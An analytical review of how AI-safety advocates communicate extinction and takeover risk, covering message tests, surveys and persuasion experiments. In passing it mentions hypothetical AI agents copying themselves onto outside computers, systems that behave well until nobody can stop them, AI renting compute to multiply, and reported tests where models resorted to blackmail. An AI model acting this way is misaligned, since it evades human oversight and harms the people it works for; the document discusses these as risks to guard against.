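Many advocates want something in between. Sherman's main fear is extinction, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning that he approaches parents about their children and neighbours about data centres, and goes on to takeover from there. Child safety is closely connected to takeover. A parent who asks why a company can't simply make its chatbot safe for teenagers will learn that developers don't fully control how their systems behave, and the argument about takeover starts from the same fact. Job losses and higher electricity bills are less closely connected, since a perfectly obedient AI could cause both.

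Leicht predicts that such a movement would lose sight of its goal. People join a movement for a few simple demands and judge it by whether it wins them. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so leaders would struggle to explain why last year's demand is now out of date, and members would drift towards general anger at technology companies.

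Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI whatever the specialists do, and that organised groups will shape the result. If people worried about takeover stay away, their concerns will be left out. On this view, the orderly expert process that Leicht compares with a messy coalition may no longer be available. A reader commenting under the article warns that a coalition built around left-wing causes could lose conservatives, whom advocates need just as much.

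Advocates could also divide the work, as Leicht recommends, among narrow groups that each speak for one set of people, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. He admires the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Unlike a disguised safety campaign, such a group is honest, provided that its members really hold the concern it represents. But Leicht also sees an advantage in outsiders not identifying the groups as mainly about AI safety. If safety donors founded and paid for them, officials could dismiss them as fronts, which is the problem he warns about.

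*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a more open division, in which at least one wing of the field goes to town halls, unions and churches to look for common ground. It suggests concentrated power as a shared concern. *We are fighting a shared battle* similarly argues that the same few companies are the source of whichever harm people fear.

Some of the intended allies don't want to join. Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, urges people who care about real-world harms to resist the "AI safety" banner, because he fears it will produce a technical bureaucracy and leave companies' appetite for data unchallenged. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they would never join a movement focused solely on extinction, because they think the arguments are wrong, but would join one about harms that are visible now. Leading with present harms might recruit this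 person, but they would probably leave or object once the movement asked for something that only makes sense if takeover is a real danger.

### Does pressure over one risk reduce another?

The indirect approach works only if public anger about one harm produces a law and that law also reduces a different risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that both can happen. In their example, suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against graver dangers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into "the environment", though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction. They also warn that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without giving regulators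 any new abilities.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* examines the Online Safety Act more closely than any other precedent. Concern about children led to the Act, which lets ministers add offences and the regulator extend its codes without new legislation. The government later extended the Act to AI chatbots, after people used the chatbot Grok to make intimate fake images. Parliament kept the law despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures. This is good evidence that public support can help a law survive and expand. But the Act has expanded by covering more of what people see and share online, which is very different from controlling how a company trains its models. The post calls the larger step to governing the most powerful systems "unproven".

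California's 2025 legislation doesn't show that concern about companion chatbots helped pass a law on catastrophic risk. Legislators passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same session as SB 53, which requires the leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. But the legislature had already considered catastrophic risk in SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed.

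The clearest example of carry-over is the defeat of a proposed freeze on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in 2025. Leicht credits genuine popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Opponents had many different worries about AI, but their victory protected the states' power to deal with all of them, including through laws like SB 53. People with different fears can more easily unite to keep a power that each of them might want to use than agree on how to use it.

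How much a new law helps with takeover depends on what it requires, as three common proposals show.

| Measure | Children's use of chatbots | Misuse | Job loss | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Reduces harm directly | No effect | No effect | Almost no effect |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Helps if reports cover harm to users | Helps if reports cover attempted attacks | No effect | Helps if reports cover systems that evade control |
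| Limit on training more powerful systems | Little effect, since today's chatbots remain | Reduces the danger from future models | Slows future losses | Reduces the risk directly while the limit holds |

Age limits are the easiest of the three to win with a campaign about children, but they are the least useful against takeover because an AI system seeking power would not particularly need teenage users. Enforcing age checks might give a regulator staff and experience that it could later use for other purposes, but legislators might also decide that they had dealt with AI and move on.

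With incident reporting, the details of the law matter most. Suppose legislators write the rule after a teenager's death and define an incident as an injury to a user. A company whose AI agent copied itself onto outside computers without hurting anyone would then have nothing to report. If the definition also covered attempts to evade human control, the law would give the government early evidence about takeover risk. A specialist helping to draft the bill could make this small change, even if the parents who campaigned for the bill had never thought about takeover. Someone would still have to act on the reports, and the reports would be of little use against a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

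A limit on training targets takeover itself, because it would prevent companies from building systems that might be capable of it. The limit would have to apply in every country that could build such systems, and officials would have to keep updating it. Leicht points out that a cap at the level of GPT-4, or at 10^25 computing operations, would be basically unworkable today.

Local campaigns against data centres may already be limiting AI training by accident, since companies with less computing power would presumably train powerful systems more slowly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the campaigns stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But most of these campaigners want to keep data centres out of their own town, and a company can satisfy them by building elsewhere.

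A parent who is angry about chatbots has an obvious reason to demand age limits and some reason to demand incident reports. They have hardly any reason to demand a ban on training larger models, because it wouldn't change their child's chatbot. An advocate who leads with familiar harms but wants that ban will still have to persuade the parent that future systems could escape human control, which is the same argument they would have made by naming takeover from the start.

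## Which AI risks do people find most motivating?

The case for leading with familiar harms rests largely on one message test. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Other researchers have found that superintelligence and loss of control tend to rank below more familiar worries, but the gap is smaller when people don't have to choose between risks. There is also little evidence that even messages about jobs get many people to act.

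### The October 2025 message test

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that people wouldn't prefer one just because it was shorter and easier to read. The weapons theme, which is about misuse, ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive.

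Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to risks that feel concrete and immediate in their own lives, and they attribute this to the psychological barriers described in the last section. The ranking only partly supports that conclusion. Hardly any Americans have experienced an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, yet that theme ranked above inequality and mental health, which affect many of them every day. The researchers suspect that global security concerns raised its score. Perhaps people also take a danger more seriously when they can picture someone causing it. If so, existential risk may fail to motivate people more because it has no obvious culprit than because it is remote.

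Personal stakes don't explain the results for jobs and children very well either. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to both themes, though most of them have left work and raised their children. Non-parents ranked children second. The pattern is similar in Britain, where *What the UK public thinks about AI* (Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, 2026) found that parents of under-18s were slightly less likely than other adults to be concerned about AI threatening children (38% against 41%). A campaign about children may therefore work best with older people.

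In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It did slightly better in their detailed results, coming last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that the story led people to wonder about regulation, which extinction warnings had not done. But people search for whatever is in the news, and the researchers warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting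 political activity.

### How the scoring works

Each person saw 15 sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18, so each message appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown.

If people saw a message 3,540 times and chose it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times, its score would be (1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.20. Scores range from −1, if everyone always chose the message as worst, to 1, if everyone always chose it as best. Trippenbach and colleagues seem to use a scale like this, since they say two of their mental health messages averaged zero because people chose them as best and worst almost equally often.

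Every set produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Unless all the themes tie, at least one must finish below zero, however good the messages are. If 30% of people would sign a petition after reading the jobs messages, 25% after reading the existential risk messages, and some share in between after reading the others, existential risk could still come last by a wide margin. It could also come last if no message produced any signatures.

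The method can also undervalue a message that a minority finds very powerful. Suppose 10% of people choose a takeover message as best every time they see it, 40% always choose it as worst, and the rest choose neither. The message would get a poor score of −0.30. But if the 10% went on to join a campaign, while everyone else preferred the jobs message and did nothing, the takeover message would have recruited more people. Campaigns depend on small, committed groups, and a population average does little to predict who will join one.

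The theme averages also rest on only three messages each, so one unpopular message can pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where people strongly disliked the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." If the other two messages averaged zero and this one scored −0.30, the theme would average −0.10. The researchers argue that theme mattered more than style, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were presented. That makes the overall ranking more believable, but three messages are still a small sample of the ways to explain existential risk. That theme also covered existential risk in general, not takeover specifically.

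Trippenbach and colleagues also had a stake in the test's result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people over AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Organisations like these may be asked to run or advise on the campaigns that the paper recommends. In their summary, they say that the test "validates" an argument they had already made from psychology and polling. They take existential risk seriously and want laws that would reduce it, so they aren't hostile to warnings about takeover. Still, the result would be more convincing if people who favour the direct approach had written the existential risk messages.

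A survey experiment that counted petition signatures would show whether each message worked at all, and by how much jobs beat takeover.

### Rating one risk at a time

In Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated each of Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and jobs. Respondents didn't have to choose between the concerns, so they could say they were very worried about several.

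Two of the concerns are close to takeover. The "ceding of more and more control to AIs", which the researchers defined as people losing their say over decisions and the future, ranked seventh. Superintelligence, defined as an AI that far surpasses humans and "gains the power to shape civilization", ranked 13th. The order fits the idea that people find takeover easier to believe when humans give power away gradually, though most of the concerns in the middle of the list were too close together to rank with confidence. The researchers didn't ask about harm to children, so their list can't confirm the other half of the MaxDiff result.

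Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general level of worry accounted for about half of the variation in answers. So the people who worry about jobs are often the same people who worry about superintelligence. This helps advocates who want to move from one subject to the other, but it doesn't show that hearing about jobs makes anyone more worried about takeover.

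In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. By that measure, loss of control concerns about as many people as jobs do, yet existential risk ranked last when people had to choose. This may be partly because loss of control and existential risk are different things, and partly because concern doesn't always lead to action.

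### Billionaires, bias and human control

Some advocates would rather talk about who controls AI than about any particular harm. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, which draws on a survey of 2,911 British adults in late 2025, recommends that campaigners present AI regulation as a way to rein in powerful technology billionaires. When asked to choose, 63.5% of respondents wanted to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1% preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. Most people who intended to vote Green (90%), Labour (62%) or for the right-wing Reform UK (55%) chose the first option. Conservatives were almost evenly split, with 47% choosing the first option and 49% the second.

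That is an unusually wide coalition, but the two options as quoted don't mention AI, so people may have been thinking of tax or newspapers. A question about AI in the same survey had a more lopsided result, with 78% wanting the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems and 10% trusting companies to manage safety themselves. Those powers would also be more useful against takeover than a general limit on the influence of the rich, because a billionaire who lost control of an AI system would be in the same position as everyone else.

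The researchers also tested two arguments for regulation, one based on wealth and one based on "takeover", each against an argument for innovation. Both easily beat the innovation argument. The takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. If "takeover" here means AI systems taking control, as seems likely, this is a rare direct test of that argument, and it did at least as well as a popular economic one. The result is small and should be replicated.

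The survey also included a dial test, in which people scored five recorded messages as they listened, from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. Afterwards they gave each message a considered score. The table shows the average score among everyone ten seconds into each message, and the considered score among a group the researchers call "Alarmed Populists". This group makes up about a fifth of British adults, and nearly all of them are worried about AI.

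| Message | Everyone, after ten seconds | Alarmed Populists, on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies pay for creative work | 61.8 | 84 |
| Give workers and unions a say | 61.9 | 79 |
| Create an independent regulator | 61.4 | 79 |
| Keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 77 |
| Lead the world in trusted AI | 62.5 | 61 |

The message about human control started lowest and was still lowest, at 66.1, when the recording ended. It then briefly fell to 49.7, just below neutral. But most groups rated it higher once they had time to reflect, and among Alarmed Populists it finished only about two points behind the workers message. Since listeners scored each message separately, last place doesn't mean they rejected it. Campaigners would be wise to choose another subject if they have only 15 seconds of someone's attention, but they have less reason to avoid this one in a longer slot.

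Focus groups in April 2026 were less encouraging. One participant said "you can just turn it off", and another called it silly to think that people would become prisoners of AI. Both were objecting to the argument for takeover risk, and a speaker who talks about jobs instead does not answer their objections.

*What the UK public thinks about AI* concludes that the best messages name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. The message about creative work accuses American technology firms of robbery and demands that they pay. Most warnings about takeover lack such an obvious villain, but a speaker could name the companies trying to build superintelligence and demand that a regulator have the power to stop them.

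FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a much larger project, involving 8,255 Americans in all. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, wanted people to understand that AI can reproduce society's biases. It didn't compare this risk with risks to jobs or children, or with AI takeover. In three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, 7,867 people either read one short message before answering questions or went straight to the questions.

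One successful message said that AI "echoes the interests of people in positions of power". People who read it agreed 6.5% more strongly than the control group that biased generative AI causes harm. A similar message that left out power changed agreement by only 1.75%, which could easily be chance. This offers some support for talking about who holds power. But FrameWorks also tested two messages about a "rigged" system, one of which blamed big corporations, and it doesn't present results for either in support of its recommendations.

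Those results cover only what people understand. FrameWorks also asked which policies people supported and how much a candidate's position on AI mattered to them, but its methods supplement doesn't report effects for these questions. Readers may have learned more about bias without becoming more likely to vote based on it.

One of the recommended messages could make takeover harder to explain. The message is that people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results, and that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it". Two versions of it reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4% and 6%. FrameWorks counts that belief as a misconception, and for the software of 2022 it mostly was. But warnings about takeover involve AI systems that no longer depend on human help, so an audience that has just learnt that humans are behind everything AI does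 has a reason to dismiss them.

### Does worry about jobs become political demand?

Jobs won the MaxDiff test, but the researchers' own focus groups raise doubts about how useful the subject is. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way may choose the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then retrain instead of taking political action.

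Battiston and colleagues tested the connection more directly in the three-country experiment described earlier, which they ran in late 2024. Before reading anything, about two-thirds of participants expected AI to reduce employment. Besides increasing demand for intervention, the pessimistic statement raised by 12.1 percentage points the share who mentioned job losses as a reason for politicians to act. But it did not significantly affect willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5, which accounts for the overall fall.

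Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid far more attention than most people pay to a campaign advert. The link to the real petition came only at the end of the survey, because the polling company didn't allow it any earlier. That probably explains some of the gap between the many who said they would sign and the few who did. The researchers also couldn't match real signatures to the statements people had read, so the finding about mobilisation depends on what people said they would do.

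Any effect on opinion was short-lived. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. Participants had read the statements only once, and a presidential election had taken place between the surveys. A campaign that repeated its message for months might have a more lasting effect.

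A more personal message might also work better than a general statement about the economy. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as taxing automation and regulating AI. But Battiston and colleagues found that their participants responded more to AI's possible effects on society than to their own prospects. In the Clearer Thinking study, too, 43% were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. So it isn't obvious that campaigners should always make the threat personal.

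AI may also be a weaker cause for politicians than other threats to jobs. Battiston and colleagues describe research by Borwein and others which found that promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was something like offshoring. Voters may not know whom to blame for AI or which workers will eventually lose out, whereas a factory that moves abroad has an owner who decided to move it and a country that gained the jobs.

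Linking AI to jobs can raise AI's profile, but not necessarily by much, because jobs aren't always near the top of voters' priorities. In the British survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but when people named the issues that mattered most to them, only 11% chose jobs, compared with 29% for the cost of living and 23% for immigration. AI was in the low single digits. Some people who want action may also see little point in asking for it, since 80% of the British public don't trust their government to control AI.

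Some people are both worried about their work and politically active. Trippenbach and colleagues estimate that about 20 million people in the five countries they studied are what they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites". Members of this group tend to have white-collar jobs, use AI a lot and join protests more often than average. They are also twice as likely as others to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, they described AI in the economy as part of a wider loss of control. They might be a good audience for a message that starts with work and moves on to AI takeover, but nobody has tested that message on them.

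Campaigners would also need to turn this worry into a specific request. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that election platforms often offer only broad proposals on AI and work. Battiston and colleagues gave participants nine policies to choose from, including a higher minimum wage, a universal income, retraining, unemployment benefits and a tax on firms that use robots. Most of the nine could help someone who loses a job to AI, but only stronger regulation of AI, and perhaps the break-up of big technology companies, could do much to reduce the risk of takeover. The pessimistic statement didn't raise support for regulation noticeably more than the optimistic one.

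## Do arguments and stories about takeover change beliefs?

The October 2025 message test ranked messages about AI against each other, but it couldn't show whether any changed readers' minds. In several before-and-after surveys and survey experiments that tested this, participants usually became somewhat more worried straight away, and the effect seems to have been largest among people new to the subject. Most of the warnings were about extinction or AI risk in general, although two studies included questions about extinction and disempowerment together, and one used a story in which people gradually lose control.

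### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave to the same short survey before and after a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people attended. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may be better placed than older kinds of AI to understand human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

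The main question was unusually close to being about takeover. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. A takeover that killed nobody would count, but the answers don't show which outcome people had in mind.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the talk. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean is a better guide to the size of the change. Participants chose one of seven bands, and the researchers treated each band as its midpoint, so the median could move only in steps. If 44 of the 89 participants had chosen 60% or higher before the talk, one more person moving up from the 40–60% band would have shifted the median by 20 points. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer as before, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

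Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups had started at about the same level, so newcomers left more worried than the experts. They may have learned something the experts already knew. But they also knew fewer counterarguments, so a skilled speaker with a bad argument might have produced the same pattern.

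Kestin and Soares had no control group, and Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and co-wrote the study. Some participants may have felt they were expected to give a higher number the second time, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the result overstates the effect. The audience was also not typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and this rose only to 96%. An hour with a good speaker can evidently change the views of people who chose to attend, but a campaign mostly has to reach people who wouldn't attend.

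### Short written arguments

Reading a single argument on a screen seems to do much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal 2024 survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

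In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large would still occur about one time in 15, so the survey is only weak evidence that the arguments worked. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, so some of the movement wasn't a change of mind.

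Counterarguments reversed the result in a first round of 40 people, where AI Impacts had listed objections under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate and only seven raised it. The round was small and wasn't a randomised comparison, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. It also seems to conflict with the Harvard result, where the audience heard objections too and still became more worried. The most likely explanation is that Soares answered the objections he heard, while the survey left them unanswered. A reader commenting on the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would be easy to test. In public debate, people warning about takeover often don't get to answer the last objection.

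One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their risk estimates. Perhaps they agreed with it as a claim about music. Someone who tells a pollster that a takeover argument is "compelling" may be no more worried about takeover than before. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

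The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example because AI speeds events up or gives people catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, ranked lower. An appeal to expert opinion ranked last, possibly because it gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates. The average participant had started at 24%, so for many people that figure was a reason to worry less.

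It would be a mistake to choose a campaign message from that ranking, since only about 45 people read each argument. To see how much luck could matter, suppose that individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is an invented but plausible figure. The standard error, meaning the typical chance error in an argument's average, is then

15 ÷ √45 ≈ 2.2 points.

The standard error for the difference between two arguments is √2 times that for a single argument, or about 3.2 points, so one argument would have to score more than six points higher than another before anyone could be confident that it was better. The average effect was 1.3 points. Even if all ten real arguments were equally good, chance alone would typically put the highest score about seven points above the lowest. Bringing the margin of error on a comparison down to one point would take about 1,700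 people per argument.

Still, the order fits the Clearer Thinking survey, in which ceding control to AI worried people more than superintelligence did.

### Longer readings and news reports

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, provide better evidence that reading can change minds. They randomly assigned 815 Americans without a background in computing to read one of five packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. Four packets were neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The fifth, which 97 people read, covered AI's dangers with extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in tests.

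People who read about the dangers became 0.40 points less positive about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive, so the gap between them was about half a point. Confidence in safety testing fell too.

The researchers called the result on loss of control inconclusive, but their figures suggest a clearer answer. To avoid repetition, they asked people to agree or disagree with different statements before and after reading. The statements before reading were mild, for example that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. The ones after were much stronger, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Agreement therefore fell in every group, whatever people had read, so the useful comparison is how far it fell in each.

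| Packet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |

Agreement fell least among people who had read about the dangers. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap of more than half a point between them and the readers on recommendation systems is far too large to be due to chance. The gap with the first language-model group could be due to chance. But the articles on language models said that nobody fully understands how these systems work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, which probably kept those readers' agreement from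 falling further. Read this way, the experiment is some of the best evidence that a text can make people more inclined to believe that humans could lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues didn't report this comparison, so somebody should repeat the experiment with the same statements before and after the reading.

Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms misleads the public, and the paired packets also offer evidence on this. One version said that nobody knows how models "think" and make decisions, and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference. Someone explaining takeover can probably worry less about using human terms than about the content, at least when people read the explanation only once.

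A news report is a more realistic test than eight pages of reading, because campaigners rarely get to hand people that much text. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that promotes public awareness of these risks, ran two rounds of surveys on reports that news organisations and YouTubers had already published. In December 2022 it recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people, split them into ten groups of 50, and showed each group one article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

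In the second round, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which said that everyone on Earth would die, raised the average estimate most, by 11 points. Another *TIME* article, co-written by the observatory's Otto Barten, was among the weakest, at about four points. The bluntest message did best, as Soares would predict. But each item had only 50 readers, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and the observatory did not include a group that saw nothing.

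The observatory also noticed that reports from outlets people trusted, such as *The Economist*, raised awareness more than reports from Fox News. But the reports differed. The Fox video was about the White House responding to concerns, which would probably have been less frightening on any channel. Showing identical articles under different mastheads would separate the effect of trust in the outlet from the effect of the content.

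The observatory's measure of awareness has a bigger problem. Participants listed three possible causes of human extinction before and after, and the observatory counted a success whenever AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. Anyone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone will easily think of AI, so a success shows memory, which is worth something to a campaign, but not necessarily belief. The observatory also scored participants who moved AI down the list the same as those who didn't change it. Scored this way, the AI Impacts survey would have had a 20% success rate, and the 15% who became less worried would not have shown up in the results.

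### Fear and hope

An Oxford master's student who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna tested whether a frightening article works better than a hopeful one. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. The first focused on the risks, the second on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third started with fear and ended with hope.

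The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. When rating existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave the highest score, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest score. But they found the article less credible, which cancelled out part of its effect.

The results were different for policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful one, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article seems to have encouraged that view. When Johanna asked about a six-month pause in AI development, support was highest among those who read the frightening article, and people who felt hopeful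 were less supportive of it.

An advocate's choice of tone should therefore depend partly on what they are asking for. For example, someone who wants a regulator needs listeners to believe that it could be effective, while someone who wants a halt may not want to sound reassuring about the work under way. Research on health campaigns also suggests this.

The dissertation can't establish much more than that. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something else about an article, such as its examples, could explain its results. She randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings or beliefs people had afterwards, so people who already liked regulation may have been more willing to say it would work. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. And because each article covered both misuse and loss of control, the results don't show which of the two frightened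 people.

### Stories

Most people find a story easier to picture than an argument. Tabi Ward tested how much this matters in an honours thesis, which *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises. She and her colleagues wrote pairs of short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. They showed each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story.

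Concern rose after every story, but it rose slightly more, by about 0.06 on the study's measure of concern, when the story had an individual victim. The difference seems to have come from vividness, because it nearly vanished when the researchers controlled for how vivid readers found each story.

None of these stories was about takeover, which has no victims yet. But the most compelling one, and the only one set in the future, described a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. So readers can picture an event that hasn't happened. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests dropping a well-known thought experiment, in which someone asks an AI for a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells, because few readers can see why this would be dangerous. It recommends an explanation in which AI systems earn money and rent computers until there are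 billions of them. This is good advice for helping readers follow the takeover argument, but Ward's experiment didn't test it. Engagious instead gets its vividness from a real incident.

Only one study, Wilson's pilot in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested a story about loss of control. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI might pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. The story made 36% of its readers "much more concerned", compared with 24% for the experts' concerns, 16% for literal goals and 8% for the analogy. It also took the longest to read, at a little over four minutes.

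The study is too weak to show that the story was better. Each text had only 25 readers, some of them Wilson's own friends and relatives, and he reports that the differences in concern could well be chance (p = 0.179). He had no control group, and he asked people how the text had affected them instead of measuring their concern before and after. He also gave them one option for becoming less concerned and three for becoming more concerned, so people who answered at random would have seemed to grow more concerned 60% of the time. In the study, 79% did, so the texts probably had some effect, but a much smaller one than you would think from that figure alone.

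A more ambitious approach puts the reader in the story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about a future event as if it had happened to them. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans either wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training, read an expert's story about medical research, or wrote about something unrelated. In another, 894 people did the same for a cyberattack on satellites.

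Writing about their own lives made both dangers feel closer to participants than reading the expert's story did, by more than a third of a standard deviation. Compared with the expert's story, it also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. The researchers had expected a bigger change on satellites because the subject is less polarising. If that is the reason, writing might have changed views on takeover more in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about it, than it would now. As at Harvard, people who knew less about the subject changed their views more.

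Telling people that the danger will arrive soon may change their beliefs much less than showing them what it would be like. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which forecasts of advanced AI within a few years barely increased people's worries about work. The experiment wasn't about takeover, but it gives advocates a reason to be wary of relying heavily on short timelines.

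### Are experts harder to persuade?

The ten self-described experts at Harvard are too few to show that experts resist persuasion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or had trained in it, most of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

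People became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic text did no better than the magazine article. Field suggests, perhaps rightly, that experts hold coherent worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that these are hard to shift. But only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. About 90% of the people he emailed never replied, and those who did may have had firmer opinions than most.

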